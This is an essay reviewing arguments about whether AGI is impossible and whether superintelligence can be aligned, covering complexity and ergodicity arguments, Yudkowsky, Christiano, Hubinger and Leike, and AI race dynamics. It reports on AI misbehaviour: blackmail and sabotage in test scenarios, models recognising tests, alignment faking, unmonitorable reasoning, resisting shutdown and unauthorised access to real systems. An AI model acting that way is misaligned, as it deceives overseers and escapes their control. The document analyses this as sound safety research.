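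Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Chess players follow the rules of the game, and people mostly write grammatical sentences. A learning method can exploit such regularities through its inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to favour some patterns over others. Image-recognition networks, for example, look for the same small shapes everywhere in a picture, which suits photographs. No method does well on every conceivable kind of data, but one with the right biases can do very well on a particular kind.

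Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out things that computers already do. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. If one replaces "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels", every step of the proof stays the same, and the conclusion becomes that no program can feasibly learn to classify the photographs. The neural network AlexNet learned to do this in 2012. The same substitution works for telling dark images from bright ones, a task that a beginner could program in a few minutes.

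Van Rooij and colleagues gave Dr. Ingenia perfect data, which simplified her task, but they also required her method to work for every efficiently sampled source. The real task might therefore be easier than hers.

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one about SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A SAT puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the solver has to find out whether some choice of true or false for each letter satisfies them all. With 100 letters there are about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations, and most computer scientists believe that no method is fast on every puzzle. But puzzles with at most two letters in each condition are easy. "A or B" means that if A is false, B must be true, which may then settle C, so a computer can follow these consequences instead of trying every combination. A particular puzzle can therefore be easy even though SAT is hard in general,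 and in the same way, the existence of some unlearnable sources of data doesn't show that human behaviour is unlearnable.

A theorem about a single fixed target faces a further obstacle, because a hardness result needs a whole family of possible targets. If there is only one, a method can have the answer built in. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a suitable program exists, so a fast method of producing it also exists: a machine that ignores the examples and prints it. Nobody knows how to build this machine, but complexity theory is about whether a fast method exists, even if nobody ever finds it.

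Defenders of the theorem could try to find such a family within human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues stress that people can take on arbitrary new problems and, with pen and paper, can in principle carry out any computation. For instance, somebody could work through a cryptographic hash, a procedure that scrambles a message so thoroughly that the result looks random. No learner could work out the procedure from messages and results alone. Guerzhoy replies that people usually write down the steps of such calculations, which makes learning easier if the data include them, and that the data may also contain code for the procedure. People can follow the procedure only because somebody has explained it to them, and a user can explain it to a language model too.

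Van Rooij has emphasised that the theorem concerns only data that a computer can generate efficiently. Guerzhoy argues that this restriction excludes too little, because a computer can also efficiently generate strings that no person would ever write. Van Rooij and Guest, who led the original team, have kept to their conclusion, and their *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI by machine learning. Establishing this would require a proof that human behaviour is one of the hard cases, which the theorem doesn't provide. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that it is one of the easy ones.

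Van Rooij and colleagues wrote the 2024 paper mainly to stop psychologists from treating AI systems as models of the human mind. One of their arguments for this doesn't depend on the theorem. An AI that gives human-like answers may not reach them as people do, just as two programs can sort the same list by entirely different steps.

### Worst cases and actual cases

The hardest cases of a problem are often much harder than the cases people actually meet. Chip designers routinely use SAT programs on puzzles with hundreds of thousands of variables, because puzzles from real circuits have a structure that the programs can exploit. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, argues that AI and other advances in computing already provide most of the benefits people would have expected if P equalled NP, while encryption remains secure. Encryption is an exception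 because its designers deliberately look for hard cases.

Guerzhoy's 2026 paper points out that a physical process on Earth has already produced creatures that use human language. If producing them is intractable, he argues, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here, and he finds it easier to doubt the standard view that P does not equal NP. But his comparison with SAT suggests that the problem might instead be intractable in general, while the case evolution solved was fairly easy. Our own evolution is also limited evidence, because we could only have arisen on a planet where intelligence evolved.

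Children are better evidence, because that selection effect doesn't explain why nearly all of them learn to talk. A child hears a sample of human speech and within a few years speaks much like the people around her. If human thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, her brain contains a learning method that works quickly on human behaviour. They could reply that evolution had already built much of the answer into her brain. But that is an inductive bias, and Dr. Ingenia may use any method, including one with strong biases. It remains uncertain whether engineers can find good enough biases.

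Existing systems also seem to meet the theorem's low standard for at least some behaviour. A language model typically chooses each word or word fragment from a list of around 100,000, and it picks the one a person wrote far more often than once in 100,000 tries. Van Rooij and colleagues would answer that systems that succeed in simple situations must fail as situations become more complex. But this prediction assumes that the theorem applies to human behaviour.

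### Complex systems and ergodicity

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend an argument that they first made in a 2022 book. In outline:

1. A computer can only run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, a living person in a natural and social environment.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
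4. So no program can reproduce human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex when its parts depend on one another, energy constantly flows through it, its behaviour depends on context, and the range of its possible states changes over time. They count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex systems. A jet engine is complicated but not complex in this sense, because engineers can write down equations for how it works.

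The formal part of their case concerns ergodicity. Take a system whose state keeps changing while the overall probabilities of its states stay the same. The system is ergodic if its states don't divide into separate regions that it can never cross between. More exactly, any set of states that the system never enters or leaves must have a probability of either 0 or 1. In 1931 the mathematician George Birkhoff proved that the average over time in such a system equals the average over all its possible states:

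lim<sub>*n*→∞</sub> (1/*n*) [*f*(*x*<sub>0</sub>) + *f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *f*(*x*<sub>*n*−1</sub>)] = E[*f*]

Here *x<sub>k</sub>* is the state after *k* steps, *f* is a quantity that can be measured in each state, and E[*f*] is its expected value. The equation holds for almost every starting state. For example, someone who rolls a fair die for years will average about 3.5, and so will a stadium full of people who each roll once. A single long history is therefore a good guide to what to expect in general.

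In a non-ergodic process the two averages can differ. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times her original wealth, a typical factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round. If everyone starts with £100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about £13,000, but a typical player has 52p. A very small number of lucky players account for almost all of the average.

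Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. Training adjusts a network to minimise its average error on past examples. The mathematical guarantee that it will do equally well on new examples holds only if those examples come from the same source. They argue that in human life the source never stays the same, so the guarantee never holds.

Landgrebe and Smith are right about the guarantee, but a system can succeed without one. A process can also be non-ergodic while its source stays the same. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, but a few lines of code simulate it perfectly, and a program that learned from the records of a million players would be just as accurate about the next million. Landgrebe and Smith warn that real complex systems are less regular than this example. That may be so, but then their conclusion depends on the separate premise that nobody can model such systems well enough,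 which the mathematics of ergodicity doesn't establish.

People face the same difficulty, because their brains also learn from a past that differs from the future. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond suitably to new situations without any preparation, which is what they mean by intelligence. They also insist that they are materialists. By their own account, then, a physical object can do this without a guarantee that the future will resemble the past, and they need to explain why no machine could.

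### Whether a machine has to model a brain

Landgrebe and Smith consider two theoretical reasons to think a machine could reach human-level intelligence. One is the universal approximation theorem, proved around 1989. It shows that a neural network with a single, large enough layer of units between input and output can match any continuous function as closely as desired over a bounded range of inputs. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can produce it.

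They reply that the theorem shows only that the network exists, not that training will find it. They add that it covers only a fixed function over a bounded range, whereas the situations people meet are open-ended and there may be no stable function to match. The point about training is correct, so the theorem is not evidence that AGI is coming. The point about stability is weaker. A person may answer the same question differently on Tuesday because of something that happened on Monday, but Monday's events can be part of the input. A language model already works this way when it reads the whole conversation before each reply.

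The other reason is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The brain is such a system, so a computer could simulate it and do whatever it does. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture. Even if it is true, they add, a simulation needs the right equations and the starting state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> particles and of everything around the brain that affects it, which nobody could ever measure. They also argue that an exact copy of one brain would show only one course of events and could not predict an open-ended world.

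The objection about measurement is strong against copying a brain particle by particle. The last objection sets too high a standard, because people can't predict an open-ended world either. A simulated brain that coped with such a world as well as a real one would already be a human-level AI.

As these replies show, Landgrebe and Smith accept that a computer could run the model of a brain if it had one, but deny that anyone could obtain the model, either by hand or by training. The 2026 taxonomy doesn't classify them, but in its terms this is closest to a claim about learnability. They sometimes make the stronger claim that processes nobody can model are not computable. That doesn't follow, because a program may exist even if nobody can find it. They call AGI mathematically impossible, but conclude that they don't think the human mind can create the mathematics required. This is a judgement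 about mathematicians rather than a theorem, and it resembles the philosophers' claim that some theories are closed to us.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument also works only if a machine needs a complete model of a person. They think it does, because they take the effects of drugs and brain diseases to show that intelligence requires the whole system to work. But these effects show only that a human brain depends on its parts. A petrol car stops when its fuel pump fails, though electric cars run without one. Partial models of complex systems can also be very useful. Forecasters predict tomorrow's weather well without tracking every molecule in the atmosphere. Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models are partial models that capture most of the rules of syntax. They offer no way of calculating how much such models must leave out, so their argument can't establish that the best ones will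 always fall short of people.

### Benchmarks and new proofs

Defenders of AI often answer arguments like these by pointing to test scores. Landgrebe and Smith reply, with good examples, that the scores are unreliable. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test of whether AI systems can fix real bugs in public software. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it after examining 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve and finding serious flaws in the tests or problem descriptions for 59.4% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, probably because those solutions were in their training data. On a newer test with some private code, leading models at first scored about 23%, compared with over 70% on the old one, though the new tasks were also longer and harder.

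Some of these flaws made the models look worse than they were, because some tests rejected correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith write that bad benchmarks weaken the evidence for general intelligence but do not show that it is impossible.

Their criticism doesn't extend to proofs of results that nobody had proved before. A model can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist, and confident writing can't get a flawed proof past a program that checks every logical step. GPT-5.5 Pro's training data, for example, could not have included any public disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. With web search switched off, the model still produced a correct or essentially correct disproof in all eight trials described in *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro*. The proof checker Lean has verified all of *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean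 Function Conjecture* (2026), although both people and AI systems contributed ideas to that proof.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on sequences of words or symbols absent from their training material. These results are strong evidence against that prediction, but weaker evidence against the rest of their view. Mathematics has explicit rules, so they can class it with the systems that computers handle well. It also allows unusually good training. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* introduced AlphaProof, which trained on millions of problems in Lean, where successful proofs could be verified with certainty. Landgrebe and Smith's doubts are more plausible for work without such a clear test.

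### Superintelligence without human likeness

Even if the Ingenia Theorem did apply to human behaviour, it would be about imitation. A program passes Dr. Ingenia's test by doing what a person might do. A superintelligence would often do something no person would have thought of, which would count as a mistake on this test. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned without any human games, so the problem of learning from human behaviour did not arise. A machine that learned science or engineering from the results of its own experiments would largely avoid the problem too.

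The theorem would still matter for social skills, which Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes. Negotiating well requires some idea of how the other side will react, so a machine would negotiate badly if no system could learn to predict people even slightly better than chance in complicated situations. But people predict one another well enough to run businesses and win elections, and a superintelligence would only have to predict people better than they do.

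Similarly, the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that AI need not stay weak just because intractable problems in general take steeply more computation as they grow, partly because a small advantage in intelligence can have large effects. For example, a superintelligence planning a delivery route through a thousand towns might be unable to guarantee the shortest route for every possible map, but human planners can't either, and it would still find shorter routes than theirs.

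Landgrebe and Smith's argument, if sound, would count more directly against superintelligence, because economies and wars are complex systems whether or not the machine dealing with them resembles a person. But human experts don't have adequate models of them either. To rule out superintelligence, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that a machine's partial models must always be worse than people's, a much stronger claim than that all such models are incomplete.

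They could also be right about politics and conversation even if machines became superhuman at mathematics, programming and chip design. Such a machine would not be a superintelligence, because it would lack too many kinds of thinking that matter. But it might still be better than people at designing machines, which is all Good's argument requires of the first machine.

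## The claim that researchers cannot make superintelligence safe

None of these attempted proofs rules out superintelligence, so it matters whether people could make one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares are the best-known defenders of the view that people can't, at least with present abilities. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment research organisations. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another web page accompanying their book, they write that alignment does not look fundamentally unsolvable. But they think people are nowhere close to solving it and, worse, cannot reliably tell whether they have solved it.

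An example with invented numbers shows why the second problem matters so much. Suppose one in every hundred proposed alignment methods would work on a superintelligence, and experts approve 90% of the methods that work but also 30% of those that don't. Out of 10,000 proposals, they would approve 90 that work and 2,970 that don't, so an approved method would have only about a 3% chance of working. If they approved only one in a thousand of the methods that don't work, that chance would rise to about 90%, even if the proposals were no better.

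### Alchemists and final failures

Yudkowsky and Soares argue roughly as follows:

1. Nature does not set fair problems, so some may be too hard for even the best scientists, or too hard to solve in time.
2. People who face such a problem often believe they have solved it when they haven't.
3. Science usually recovers from such mistakes because experiments fail and scientists eventually change their minds.
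4. A failed attempt at an aligned superintelligence may leave nobody alive to learn from it.

Their main example of the second step is alchemy. Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold, and many were sure they had found the secret. The goal was possible. A gold atom has three fewer protons than a lead atom, and physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, have turned tiny amounts of lead into gold. But nothing the alchemists knew could have enabled them to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares think knowing how to make gold should feel different from having an impressive theory that doesn't work, yet the alchemists could not tell the difference.

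Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of alignment researchers to alchemists is in one way even more worrying than they suggest. Medieval goldsmiths could already test whether a metal was gold, so alchemists could check their results, and many kept believing in alchemy anyway. But Yudkowsky and Soares picked a field famous for having failed, and plenty of engineers have been confident in a difficult plan and turned out to be right. Alchemy proves that a whole field can fool itself for centuries, but we can't infer from it how likely alignment researchers are to do the same.

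The fourth step makes alignment different from chemistry. A superintelligence with the wrong aims would have a reason to stop people from changing it or switching it off, and it would be better at planning than they are. A chemist with a wrong theory gets a disappointing result and can try again. Scientists often cling to their theories long after the evidence contradicts them, and humanity can survive this because most scientific mistakes would not cause human extinction.

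### Human intelligence augmentation

If human judgement is the weak point, one solution is to improve it. Yudkowsky and Soares propose human intelligence augmentation, which means making people smarter by biological or technical means, so that they could solve alignment. They imagine a team of researchers one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, perhaps created by genetic engineering. They say biotechnology researchers have told them of promising approaches. But they are very uncertain whether the plan would work and want people to explore other options too.

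Augmenting researchers is meant to improve their judgement more than their speed. Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks made its effects obvious. Augmented researchers might go further and notice whenever they were rationalising or looking only for evidence that suited them. Ideally, every plan they expected to work would work. They would also have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, so Yudkowsky and Soares think they would mostly share our basic motives, whereas an AI clever enough to solve alignment would first need to be aligned itself.

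But people even cleverer than Einstein might still fool themselves. Isaac Newton wrote about a million words on alchemy, and Einstein spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that this is why they want people who surpass Einstein, but nobody has met such people, so we can't know whether their confidence would be reliable. Chemistry replaced alchemy mainly because chemists had better methods, such as weighing everything that went into a reaction and came out of it, not because they were cleverer than Newton. Those methods wouldn't satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, because they depend on being able to fail and try again, but they suggest that judgement can improve without cleverer people.

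Augmentation is also slow. A child conceived in 2027 with improved genes would probably not be doing research until about 2050. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that augmentation couldn't save anyone from a superintelligence built in 2028 or 2032. They think that even if a quicker method worked on adults, the augmented researchers would need years or decades to design a safe superintelligence, and would lose a race against companies that train systems nobody understands. They therefore want governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI first. They add that people who dislike augmentation can still support the shutdown.

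The plan therefore depends on a very long halt. In late 2026 Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered this a substantial delay because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A twenty-year halt would be more than 170 times as long as six weeks, and every company would have to take part.

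Another objection is that a small group of geniuses in charge of building a superintelligence might use it to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares think this worry is reasonable, and they would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution, which they think would be much easier than aligning a mind unlike ours. They may be right, but some humans do seize power when they can, and selecting for visible altruism also favors people who are good at faking it. An AI that behaves well only while people are watching poses the same problem.

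### Learning before the first critical try

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts much of this argument but not its conclusion. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he responds to Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone. He agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently taking control from people. He also agrees that nobody has ensured that alignment can be solved. Researchers in other fields often choose problems that look just out of reach, but people work on alignment because it is important, and it may be much harder.

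Christiano objects that Yudkowsky conflates two claims. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time that failure would be irreversible, but he rejects the claim that they can't learn anything useful from experiments before then. Apollo 11, for example, landed people on the Moon at the first attempt, after Apollo 10 had flown a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and engineers had learned from many earlier flights and accidents.

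Christiano expects alignment researchers to learn in a similar way. They can build small-scale examples of alignment failures and try to fix them, and they can study how an AI might deceive its developers before any AI can do it well. But he thinks companies can make valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it before it's too late. He concludes this makes the problem much harder for institutions but not so much harder for science.

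Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky is too quick to conclude that a method is hopeless because one version of it fails. Researchers need only one version that works, and future researchers will be able to choose the details. Yudkowsky readily assumes that a future AI will find some way around its restrictions, even if nobody can say how, but Christiano thinks he doesn't give future researchers the same credit.

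Christiano considers MIRI's own lack of success weak evidence too. Its researchers tried and failed to find a formula for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. But he thinks MIRI would also fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve, and society as a whole had put very little effort into alignment. He concludes that we mostly don't know how hard alignment is. He doesn't find this very reassuring, because alignment may be very hard, and people may fail even if it's easy.

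A defender of the safety claim can reply that Apollo 10 flew around the same Moon as Apollo 11, whereas a weak AI, unlike a superintelligence, couldn't take over even if it tried. Its good behaviour may therefore reflect only a lack of opportunity. Christiano expects developers to keep training AI as its abilities gradually increase, so each system would be only slightly more capable than the last. That would help, but at some point a failure would be irreversible for the first time. The disagreement is largely about how much researchers can learn from the systems before that point about the ones after it.

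### Hubinger and Leike

AI developers have since run many of the experiments that Christiano hoped for, and some researchers have become much more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. He argues that progress has been smooth and that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, so people can learn from many failed attempts at alignment.

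Two senior researchers at Anthropic interpret the evidence differently. Evan Hubinger, who leads the team that looks for flaws in the company's alignment work, thinks most current language models are fairly well aligned. But in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) he argues that this tells us little about later models. He uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from trivial to building a steam engine, then the Apollo programme, and finally the P versus NP question. If developers only had to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, he would put alignment at the steam engine level or below and expect them to succeed. But he thinks it could still be as hard as Apollo, or even close to P versus NP.

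One of Hubinger's reasons is that people can still check what AI systems do. If a person can read a record of a model's actions and see what went wrong, developers can correct the model and try again. A system smarter than its overseers might do things too complicated for them to follow, leaving them no reliable way to tell good behaviour from bad.

His other reason is that a model may behave well in the situations people check but badly elsewhere. In early 2024 he estimated the chance that each of three causes of this would be catastrophic:

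| Possible cause of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | Hubinger's view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text, even with no further training | 5–10% | Less likely, at 1–5% |
| Later training that accidentally favours a harmful character | 10–15% | It has happened, but so far in forms that are easy to detect |
| Heavy training on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | The most worrying, and developers have hardly begun such training |

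The last of these involves reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. If developers trained an AI to run a company for years, training would favour systems that acquire money and influence, because these help with almost any long-term goal. It might also produce a system with long-term goals of its own. If those goals differed from its developers', the system would have a reason to pretend to be aligned, because the developers might otherwise change its goals. Once it was pretending well, it would get the same scores as an aligned system, so training would not correct it.

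Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He was nervous in early 2025 because models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning often lied or cheated on programming tests, but later models improved quickly. Anthropic measures this with automated audits, in which one AI tries to tempt a model into misbehaving and another judges the result. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the company's models from May. Claude Opus 4.5 did better still in November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about as good.

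Models might do well on these audits only because they recognise them as tests. Anthropic found that one set of training data had made Opus 4.5 much more likely to suspect a test. After developers removed the data, the model suspected tests less often and misbehaved less. Leike therefore thinks recognising tests explains only a small part of the improvement.

Leike and Hubinger reach different conclusions, but both support using AI to do alignment research. Leike says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what models produce, and he calls aligning a superintelligence an unsolved problem. But he thinks people only need to align an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research, which could then do the rest. Hubinger expects that people may still have to solve some of the hard parts themselves.

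Amodei wrote in December 2026 that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts this instead of arguing for it.

### How well alignment training carries over

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so alignment depends on whether good behaviour carries over to new ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic with fictional situations in which a model could reach its goal by acting unethically. In one, the model learns from a company's emails that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Averaged over the three kinds of test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of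 the time.

The team first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. They then produced new examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values and explained why it was refusing, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

The team got the same result with a quite different kind of data, in which a user, rather than the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests. The team had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

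The advice also improved the model's behaviour more widely, producing the best overall result on a separate set of automated audits. Training on situations like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on those audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can hide a problem without fixing it. A model that has practised for a test may pass it and still behave badly elsewhere.

This weakens some of Leike's evidence. He points out that rates of behaviour such as blackmail have been close to zero in these tests since Sonnet 4.5. But Kutasov and colleagues, who include Leike and Hubinger, report that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on situations similar to the tests. It still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. Opus 4.5 is better evidence for Leike, because it also scored zero without being trained on situations similar to the tests.

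In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that later training was meant to make the model harmless and didn't reward gaining money or influence over a long period, so it didn't test what worries Hubinger most. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods would not necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

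In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models can receive identical alignment training and still end up with different values, because they were trained earlier on different documents about how they were supposed to behave. Developers can therefore use such documents as another way to influence a model's values. The finding also means that the examples of good behaviour used in training don't fully determine which values a model learns.

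Later evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, which found that some kinds of training carry over much better than others, but those experiments used older models and a limited set of tests. Anthropic has also investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems, so good results in fictional situations had evidently not ruled out serious misbehaviour in real ones.

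### From present models to superintelligence

Experiments on present models can test some of the reasons for pessimism. In 2019 prominent AI researchers were still debating whether an AI could ever learn to understand human values. Language models now understand them fairly well because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, although an AI can understand what people value without caring about it. Experience has also led Hubinger to lower his estimate of the danger from text prediction.

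Experiments on present models can't directly show what will happen when people no longer understand what an AI is doing. Nearly all the successes so far required people, or AI systems that people could check, to recognise bad behaviour. Failures are more informative than successes. If training doesn't carry over from one kind of office task to another, there is little reason to trust it to carry over to a superintelligence, whereas success on both tasks would be only early evidence that it might.

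Tests also can't easily show that a failure rate is low enough. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, a system that made a million similar decisions a day would fail about 3,000 times a day, even if real situations were exactly like the tests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Transformer, thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to bring the risk down to the level people accept from nuclear reactors. Passing a few thousand tests can't show that a system is that safe.

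Present models are easy to study partly because many of them write out their reasoning before they act. Hubinger notes that misaligned models have so far often stated their bad intentions in that reasoning. But this advantage is already weakening. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model.

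Researchers could get around this if they could read a model's thoughts from its neural network. Hubinger has high hopes for this approach, called interpretability, because a cleverer model may get better at acting aligned without getting better at hiding its thoughts. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the company Goodfire, reported encouraging results on GPT-2 XL, an early language model. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons, the small units that make up the network. With modern AI tools, he estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

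Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that neurons with innocent meanings could still combine to form part of a harmful plan, and that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz calls the work an important advance but says it doesn't mean alignment will soon be solved. His impression was that the work had made Yudkowsky only slightly less pessimistic.

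Researchers can also test their methods by building models with hidden flaws and seeing whether the methods find them. Hubinger considers this one of the best ways to prepare, because the researchers know what is wrong with each model and can tell when a method has missed it. They could also use such models to study the effects of training on long real-world tasks before companies train their products that way. But researchers have to think of each flaw before they can build it into a model, and a superintelligence might have one that nobody had thought of.

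## The claim that human institutions are not up to the problem

A handful of good researchers might invent a test that caught every hidden flaw in an AI system. It would protect people only if every company training powerful AI heard about the test, believed in it and used it, even when a rival could get ahead by skipping it. Getting every company to use it is a job for funders, company boards, regulators and governments, and the institutions claim is that they can't do it.

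The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon described the general problem in *The Ingenuity Gap* (2000). By ingenuity he means ideas for solving practical problems. Some are technical, such as a drought-resistant crop, and some are social, such as a court system that farmers trust enough to sign contracts. A society has an ingenuity gap when it needs more of these ideas than it can supply. Homer-Dixon thinks people widen the gap by making their world faster and more complicated. Often the shortage is of social ingenuity, partly because people who benefit from existing rules resist changes to them. The idea is hard to test, since nobody can measure how much ingenuity a society needs until it has coped or failed.

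Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) gives three reasons why a society full of capable people can leave an improvement unmade. The people who decide may gain nothing from deciding well, or may be unable to tell which of their advisers is right. Or everyone may be stuck in an arrangement because anyone who left it on their own would be worse off. One of his examples is a soybean-oil product that American hospitals fed intravenously to babies who could not digest food. The product could damage their livers. Doctors in Boston reported in 2006 that a fish-oil product already sold in Europe seemed to reverse the damage, but American regulators did not approve it until 2018. The regulators had some excuse, because few of the studies had assigned babies to the two products at random.

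### Telling sound work from unsound

Yudkowsky has since made a similar complaint about alignment. In a 2023 post, *I no longer believe that this civilization as it stands would get to alignment*, he said that even 30 to 50 years of hard work would not be enough. He thinks we would first have to augment human intelligence, because today's civilisation and its academic bureaucracy are "not able to tell whether or not alignment work is real or bogus".

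An example with invented numbers shows how decades of extra time could fail to help. Funders who can't judge research directly have to go by signs such as the number of papers. Suppose half of a field's money goes to sound work and half to unsound work, which takes a third as long to publish. If funders award the next grants in proportion to papers, unsound work will get 75% of the money, then 90%, then 96%. The people who do it will also become most of the field's reviewers. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath simulated competing laboratories in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) and got a similar result. Standards still fell, though more slowly, when the simulated laboratories repeated one another's experiments.

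How far a field can go wrong depends on how often its claims are tested against what actually happens. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed very accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Hospitals had adopted something that didn't work, as Yudkowsky would expect, but other people could find this out by comparing the tool's predictions with which patients developed sepsis.

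Alignment researchers sometimes get corrections like this too. For example, Anthropic's separate audits exposed the weakness of training a model on situations that resemble its tests. So Yudkowsky's claim is too strong if he means all alignment work. It is more plausible for work on systems much more capable than today's, because nobody can yet test the results on such systems.

### Competition that punishes caution

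Even if everyone could recognise a good safety method, competition might stop companies from using it. Suppose developers A and B are both trying to build a superintelligence. The first to succeed gains 10 units of whatever it values and the other gains 2, unless there is a catastrophe, which leaves both with nothing. The chance of a catastrophe is 20% if the winner hurried and zero if it was careful. A developer that hurries while its rival is careful always wins. If both hurry or both are careful, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives each developer's average result, based on these invented numbers.

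| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1.6, B gets 8 |
| **A hurries** | A gets 8, B gets 1.6 | A gets 4.8, B gets 4.8 |

If B is careful, A gets 8 by hurrying and 6 by being careful. If B hurries, A gets 4.8 by hurrying and only 1.6 by being careful. A therefore does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 4.8 when they could have had 6. They also expose everyone else to a 20% chance of catastrophe, which doesn't appear in the table.

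The outcome depends on what developers believe about the danger. A developer gains by hurrying against a careful rival only if the chance of catastrophe is below 40%, because above that its average result falls below 6. If both developers thought the chance was 50%, each would prefer to be careful as long as it trusted the other to do the same. But each would still hurry if it expected its rival to, because its own care would not remove the danger its rival created. Sharing the benefits would also help. If coming second were worth 8 instead of 2, a developer would gain by hurrying against a careful rival only if the chance of catastrophe was below 10%.

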